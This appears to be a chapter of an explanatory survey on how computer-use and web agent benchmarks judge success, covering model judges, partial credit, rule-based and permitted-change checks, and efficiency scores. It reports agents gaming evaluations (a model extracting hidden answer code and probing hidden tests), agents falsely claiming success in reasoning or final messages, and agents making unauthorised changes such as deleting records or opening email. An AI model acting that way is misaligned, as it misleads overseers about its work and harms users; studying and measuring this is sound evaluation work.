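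An automatic judge can also get many verdicts wrong and still produce a success rate close to the human one. For Operator, the success rate was 58.3% according to WebJudge and 61.3% according to people, a difference of about nine runs. But they disagreed on 16.3% of the runs, or about 49, so WebJudge must have rejected about 29 runs that people passed and passed about 20 that people rejected. Most of these errors cancelled out in the success rate, but they may not for other agents. WebJudge's figure for Claude Computer Use 3.7 was nine points too low.

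WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final message, because false claims in such messages misled WebVoyager's judge. As a result, it can't detect wrong answers on tasks that ask for information, such as when an agent opens the page with the cheapest flight but tells the user the wrong price.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges against their experts' judgments. None had an overall precision above 70%, and none was best on every benchmark. GPT-4o was the most precise on WebArena, at 70.2%, while versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most precise on VisualWebArena and AssistantBench. The table compares several judges with the official checks, and its last column gives the ratio $R/P$.

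| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Measured success relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 1.40 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |

The official checks missed many successes, while the model judges often accepted runs that had failed. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another, the user asked for the second item in the second row. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted this claim.

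Later judges are better. On the same runs, WebJudge with o4-mini reached a precision of 82.0%, nearly as high as that of the official checks. However, it was also more conservative. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena runs, it reported a success rate of 33.3%, while the experts found 55.1%. Across three of the benchmarks, its success rates differed from the experts' by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the official checks. With GPT-4o, WebJudge had a lower precision of 73.7%, but its success rates differed from the experts' by an average of only 5.9 points.

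The better choice depends on the purpose. A developer who uses a judge to pick successful runs for training needs high precision, because the agent will be trained on every failed run that the judge passes. For estimating a success rate, it matters more that false passes and false failures cancel out.

Developers can also take a vote among several judges. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for web, desktop and phone, used a majority of five GPT-4.1 verdicts as one of its criteria on WebArena. If each verdict were right 85% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But five verdicts from the same model on the same evidence are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misses the word "buy" once will probably miss it again.

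Better evidence may help more than extra votes. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots from their two model judges, one found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

The live leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web lists human and automatic scores separately. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains it, requires automatic scores to come from WebJudge with o4-mini, and has outsourced the human reviews, so results take a few days. Each agent must start from the website named in the task, and its action history must exclude anything the agent wrote about its own progress. Requiring the same judge for every agent makes automatic scores more comparable, which matters because two judges ranked GUI-Libra-8B and GPT-5 in opposite orders. But every team developing against the leaderboard is then graded by the same fallible model, so agents may become fitted to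 its biases.

### Full completion and partial credit

A pass-or-fail result gives little information about how well an agent performed on a long task. An agent that does nothing gets the same score of zero as one that prepares an expense claim correctly for an hour and then attaches the wrong receipt.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, therefore reports two scores. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original, and each has an average of about 27 checkpoints. These resemble key nodes, but the software applies all of them to the final state, in no fixed order. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that teach themselves to use new software, writes out both scores. If $s_i$ is the score between 0 and 1 on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

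$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$$

The binary score counts only perfect results. In the June 2026 paper, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Both come from the same runs. The tasks it didn't fully complete therefore earned an average of

$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%$$

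of the available credit.

The two scores can also rank agents differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher binary score than GPT-5.5 (18.2% to 13.0%) but a slightly lower partial score (48.9% to 49.5%).

A later partial score of 72.6% would be a gain of about 18 points over the comparable score of 54.8%. Comparing it with 20.6% instead would make the gain look like 52 points. A partial score of 72.6% also doesn't determine how many tasks an agent completed. An agent that earned 72.6% of the credit on every task would have a binary score of zero, while one that completed 72.6% of the tasks and got no credit on the rest would have a binary score of 72.6%.

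The set of tasks may differ too. The June results cover all 108 tasks in the 24 June release, while *RSIAgent* uses 82 tasks from the 8 August release that don't need the internet. A fair comparison has to use the same score, release and tasks, and preferably the same step limit.

Full completion is a strict standard when a task has so many checkpoints. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about 25% of tasks. This standard is right if the user needs a claim that the finance department will accept. But a single faulty checkpoint can turn a perfect result into a failure, so the quality of the checks matters more than in a short task.

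*OSWorld 2.0* checked whether its scoring programs rejected correct solutions or accepted incorrect ones. A coding agent wrote tests for each program, two people completed each task independently, and several strong agents then attempted it. These attempts exposed solutions that the original annotator hadn't expected. Reviewers also looked for ways to get credit without doing the task. In one example, the user asks for the shortest walking route, but a check of only the stops along the way would accept a driving route.

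Some results, such as an edited photo or the tone of an email, still need a model judge. The designers gave these judges yes-or-no checklists and tested them on labelled examples. Model judgements account for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score for any single task. This seems a reasonable compromise, since programs are better than models at confirming an amount of money but worse at recognising an apology.

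### What it costs to check results

Building OSWorld took nine computer science students more than three months and about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task. For each task, setting up the starting state took about an hour, and writing and examining the check took about two. Mind2Web based its workers' pay on an estimate of about five minutes to record a task, which excludes the researchers' time.

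Result checks need maintenance after release because software updates can break a getter that reads a program's internal files, and a live website can change overnight. Xue and colleagues examined 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. They plan to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years will come from somewhat different tests.

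Websites also try to block automated visitors. AssistantBench's five broken tasks in Dong and colleagues' audit involved CAPTCHAs and search engines that returned errors.

Running the agents is expensive too. Claude Opus 4.8's best *OSWorld 2.0* run cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks. Few university groups could afford to repeat that run often enough to measure how much the score varies by chance, or to rerun it after every small change to an agent. Step matching is still cheaper for such frequent tests.

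Result checks also give developers little guidance about what to fix. Partial credit shows which parts of the result are missing but not why. To find the causes, Dong and colleagues read the 122 runs that had really failed and looked for the earliest mistake that made each one fail. Planning problems accounted for 35.2% of these runs. In another 29.5%, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. Only 13.9% failed because of errors in carrying out a sensible plan, such as choosing the wrong control or losing information between steps.

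Step matching gives feedback at every step, but it would miss the second of these problems. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". In a replay, the next recorded screen would have appeared after the first click.

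## When the way a task is done matters as well as the result

A final-state check gives the same mark to every run that ends in the state it inspects. It can therefore accept good routes nobody recorded, but it can also accept bad ones, which is the best objection to scoring results alone. For example, two runs can leave the same order in a shop's database even though one agent also signed the user up to a mailing list or used an account it had no permission to open.

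### Five ways to buy the same coffee

Suppose a user asks for one bag of a shop's cheapest ground coffee, sent to their home address. The shop has already ticked a newsletter box on the checkout page. Five agents place the correct order, and a program looks up the order's product, quantity and address.

| What the agent did besides ordering | Check of the order | Comparison of the shop's whole database | Log of every action |
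|---|---|---|---|
| Unticked the newsletter box | Passes | No unwanted change | Nothing harmful |
| Left the box ticked | Passes | Shows the subscription | Shows it |
| Permanently deleted the user's saved office address, so that the shop would use the home one | Passes | Shows the deletion | Shows it |
| Typed the user's address into an outside coupon site | Passes | Shows nothing | Shows it |
| Opened the user's email without permission to get a sign-in code | Passes | Shows nothing | Shows it |

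The subscription and the deleted address are really part of the result. The check missed them only because it looked at a single order. A broader check would find them, but it would also find harmless differences in the shop's database, such as a list of recently viewed products, and somebody would have to choose which ones to ignore.

The coupon site and the email appear only in a record of what the agent did, not in the shop's database. Even with that record, deciding whether the user would have minded requires a rule or a reviewer.

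### When forbidden methods change the score

How an evaluation treats forbidden methods can matter more than anything else in it. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks were software problems rather than browser tasks, but the scoring question is the same.

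METR says a model is cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

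| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The runs are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR also thinks the prompt and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A benchmark that penalises forbidden methods therefore has to state clearly which methods are forbidden.

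### Would a recording catch the difference?

A person's recorded actions show how a task was done, but that may not be enough reason for benchmarks to go back to comparing agents with them. Suppose a careful annotator buys coffee in six steps: searching for it, opening the cheapest product, adding it to the basket, opening the checkout, unticking the newsletter box and placing the order.

An agent that leaves the box ticked presses "Place order" at the fifth step, which doesn't match the annotator's action. The replay then shows the box unticked, so the agent matches the sixth step and scores 5/6, or 83%. An agent that finds the coffee through the shop's "Coffee" menu instead of the search box, and otherwise copies the annotator, also scores 83%. Neither gets a complete match, so the results don't distinguish an unwanted subscription from a harmless choice of menu.

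If the annotator overlooked the box, the recording has only five steps. The careless agent now matches all five, while an agent that unticks the box scores 80%.

When a benchmark scores each step against a recorded human sequence, an agent that would have typed the user's address into ten coupon sites may lose credit for only one step, even though doing so would have seriously harmed the user.

A complete match with a carefully made demonstration offers some reassurance, since a person took the same route without obvious harm. But a recording shows only one permitted route. It doesn't show which departures from that route are harmful, and a benchmark needs that information to score an agent's path fairly.

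### Writing the rules down

One way to specify how a task should be done is to state what the agent must not do. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business web applications. A rule might require the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, bar it from financial reports or forbid it to invent a missing email address. The agent receives the rules with each screen.

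If $C_i$ is 1 when the agent completes task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is the number of rule violations in that run, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{completion under policy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_i = 0]$$

Any route is acceptable as long as it finishes the task and breaks no rule. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no violation | Share of completions that were compliant |
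|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager's agent | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
| **Average** | **24.3%** | **15.0%** | **62%** |

More than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation. The weakest agent appears the most compliant, which Levy and colleagues attribute to how seldom it got far enough for a rule to apply. The scores are also generous, because an agent gets credit if any of three attempts succeeds. When all three attempts had to succeed without a violation, the agents passed only 2% to 5% of tasks.

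Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Some of this drop is expected, because each extra rule adds a chance of a violation, just as each extra step adds a chance of a miss.

Some rules take much more work to encode than others. A program can easily check for a confirmation message before a deletion. But testing whether an agent handles an error properly requires an application that produces the error on demand, and testing whether it resists hidden instructions requires someone to write and plant them.

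The checks can also bring back the problems of matching a recording. To decide whether an agent asked for consent, the software measures how similar the agent's message is to a template, so an agent that asks in unexpected words could fail. Another check looks for a specified sequence of actions, which is sensible if the rule requires that sequence but risky if the sequence is only how the author would comply.

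The biggest gap is in unwritten rules. *SEAM* (2026) tests everyday hazards, such as allergies and interactions between medicines, that an agent can recognise only by combining two harmless-looking facts. For example, a grocery order might look safe until the agent connects it with a message about a guest's nut allergy. The task doesn't state the danger, so testing whether an agent follows stated rules wouldn't cover it.

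### Listing what the agent may change

A benchmark can instead list the changes the user has authorised and treat any other change as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made, $A$ the set the user authorised and $B$ a small set of bookkeeping changes that the benchmark always permits, then the violations are

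$$W \setminus (A \cup B)$$

that is, everything in $W$ that is in neither of the other sets. Suppose the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. Sending the reply is in $A$. If the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment is a violation, however helpful the agent meant it to be. The program works from the log of the run, so it also catches a change that the agent later reversed.

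Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 89.2% of runs met the goal and 15.2% included an unauthorised change. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% (252 runs) included one, but about 192 of those 252 came from 45 tasks that have no goal conditions, so every run passes the goal check automatically. In these tasks the request is ambiguous, such as forwarding "the Q3 Plan email" when there are two, and the agent is supposed to ask before changing anything. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 6.4%.

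Unauthorised changes are a much smaller problem, but they still separate models with nearly equal success rates. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%. Counting the ambiguous tasks, GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

If a benchmark lists the permitted changes instead of the forbidden ones, nobody has to foresee every way an agent could overstep, but someone still has to judge what a request includes. Three outside annotators reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78, which matched the benchmark's judgement in 72 cases, and they split on some others. Counting only the changes visible outside the workspace would halve the overall violation rate, to 7.6%.

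The method also does not detect anything the agent only reads. In the coffee example, it would catch the subscription and the deleted address but not the opened email. It also relies on tools that report each change in a structured form. A click on an ordinary website produces no such report, so a benchmark for computer-use agents would have to use the site's records or the screen to determine what each click had changed.

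In a test on 115 tasks, instructing three models to seek confirmation cut their unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals they met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would capture the drop in goals met but not the reduction in unauthorised changes.

### Asking a judge to review the run

Reviewers can judge how an agent did a task without a complete list of rules in advance. In AgentRewardBench, experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it kept repeating actions without making progress. An agent that bought several unrequested products would be marked for side effects even if it also bought the right one.

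Lù and colleagues then put the same questions to model judges:

| Judge | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall | Repetition: precision | Repetition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% | 82.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o, with a text description of the final page | 7.7% | 91.7% | 80.4% | 96.9% |

The judges were good at spotting repetition, which is visible in the list of actions, and very poor at spotting side effects. The published figures imply that the experts marked about 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) for side effects. GPT-4o flagged roughly 860 runs and found 66 of the 72. Its precision was therefore 7.7%, hardly better than the 6.5% expected from flagging runs at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the runs with side effects.

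These are older models, but better ones won't entirely remove the difficulty, because a judge has to know what each action changed and whether the user would have wanted it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which looks for harmful behaviour that ordinary instructions can trigger, has a model summarise every action and its effect before any judgement of whether the agent overstepped.

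*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate judge than WebJudge. Like WebJudge, it lists criteria for the task and picks out the relevant screenshots, but it also checks in a separate pass for unrequested actions with real consequences, such as adding a warranty to a purchase. It then gives one verdict on how well the agent worked and another on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

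Judgments of process and outcome often differ. On Online-Mind2Web, an agent built on GPT-5 passed on process in 64.9% of runs and on outcome in 48.6%. An agent can therefore score well on process and still fail to deliver what many users asked for.

Judging the process is also harder for people than judging the outcome. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. On 106 runs, kappa between human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. The model judge's agreement with them was similar, at 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for process. These figures describe the overall verdicts and don't show how reliable the search for side effects is.

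A process judge can bring an annotator's habits back into the score. Rosset and colleagues found that models often invented requirements when writing criteria, and changed their design to prevent this. But their examples of avoidable mistakes include not using available filters. If the judge took that example literally, an agent that reads every fare from a page's code would lose process points for not filtering, much as it fails to match the annotator's step when steps are compared directly.

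For the four lapses in the coffee example, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Preparation | What it could catch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a recording | One session per task | Any of them, as a missed step | Harmless departures lose the same credit |
| Stated rules | Writing and coding each rule | Any that a rule covers | Hazards nobody listed |
| Permitted changes | A list for each task and a log of changes | The subscription, the deletion and perhaps the coupon site | Unauthorised reading, and disputes over what a request includes |
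| Review by a judge | Instructions, and human verdicts to test the judge against | Any visible in the run | False alarms, missed cases and invented requirements |

For actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, stated rules or lists of permitted changes seem worth the effort, since a program can apply them consistently. A judge is more useful for finding problems nobody anticipated, with a person reviewing what it flags.

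### Using a person's step count as a yardstick

An agent can follow every rule and still take so long that the user would rather have done the task themselves. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of double-spacing two paragraphs, which took an agent 12 minutes and should take a person with basic computer experience under 30 seconds.

They produced a human trajectory for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, aiming for the fewest steps a person would need. Two graduate students built the set, checked each other's work and confirmed that every trajectory passed OSWorld's own check. The agent doesn't have to follow these trajectories. Only their length enters the score:

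$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \cdot \frac{h_i}{a_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it didn't, $h_i$ is the human step count and $a_i$ is the agent's. If a person needs six steps to buy the coffee, an agent that succeeds in 12 scores 0.5. An agent that also succeeds in six scores 1, whichever route it follows, and one that succeeds in four scores 1.5.

Using the recording only for its step count is much easier to defend than treating its actions as the answer. The result check decides whether the agent succeeded, and the person's habits affect the score only through the number of steps. If the person overlooked a shortcut, the ratio of the person's steps to the agent's is too high by the same factor for every successful agent. This gives the task too much weight in the average, but it doesn't change which of two successful agents scores higher on that task.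 Matching steps against the same recording would penalise an agent that found the shortcut.

The final score in the OSWorld-Human paper is less convincing. Abhyankar and colleagues multiply $E$ by a penalty for wasting steps on failed tasks:

$$\text{weighted efficiency} = E \cdot \left(1 - \frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

where $\bar a_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps in failed runs and $S$ is the step limit. The penalty doesn't depend on how many runs failed. Suppose an agent completes 368 of the 369 tasks in exactly the human number of steps, but uses all 50 permitted steps on the last one and fails. Its score is zero. An agent that completes only 69 tasks at human efficiency and gives up on the other 300 after five steps scores 16.8%.

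The penalty also affects the paper's main finding, that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The 2.7 is the best agent's completion rate (41.4%) divided by its weighted efficiency (15.6%), so it includes the penalty for failed runs as well as the extra steps in successful ones. If the penalty had reduced the score by 40%, $E$ would have been 26%, and the agent would have needed only about 1.6 times as many steps as a human when it succeeded. The 4.3 comes from a stricter count, which treats several human actions as one step if a person could plan them all from the same screen.

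The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of time. On one task, two agents needed 50 and 54 steps, but the second took almost twice as long because it asked a model for several possible plans at every step. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a later benchmark of agent speed, notes that several developers now report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified. When success rates are that high, time and cost may be more useful than success rates for choosing an agent.

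An efficiency score can't replace a check on side effects, because the harmful route is sometimes shorter. Leaving the newsletter box ticked saves a click, and so does deleting a record without asking. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scores agents separately on what they achieved, how efficiently they worked, how well they served and informed the user, and whether they followed the rules. An agent that left the newsletter box ticked would score slightly higher on efficiency, but it would lose points on the rules only if one of them covered newsletters.
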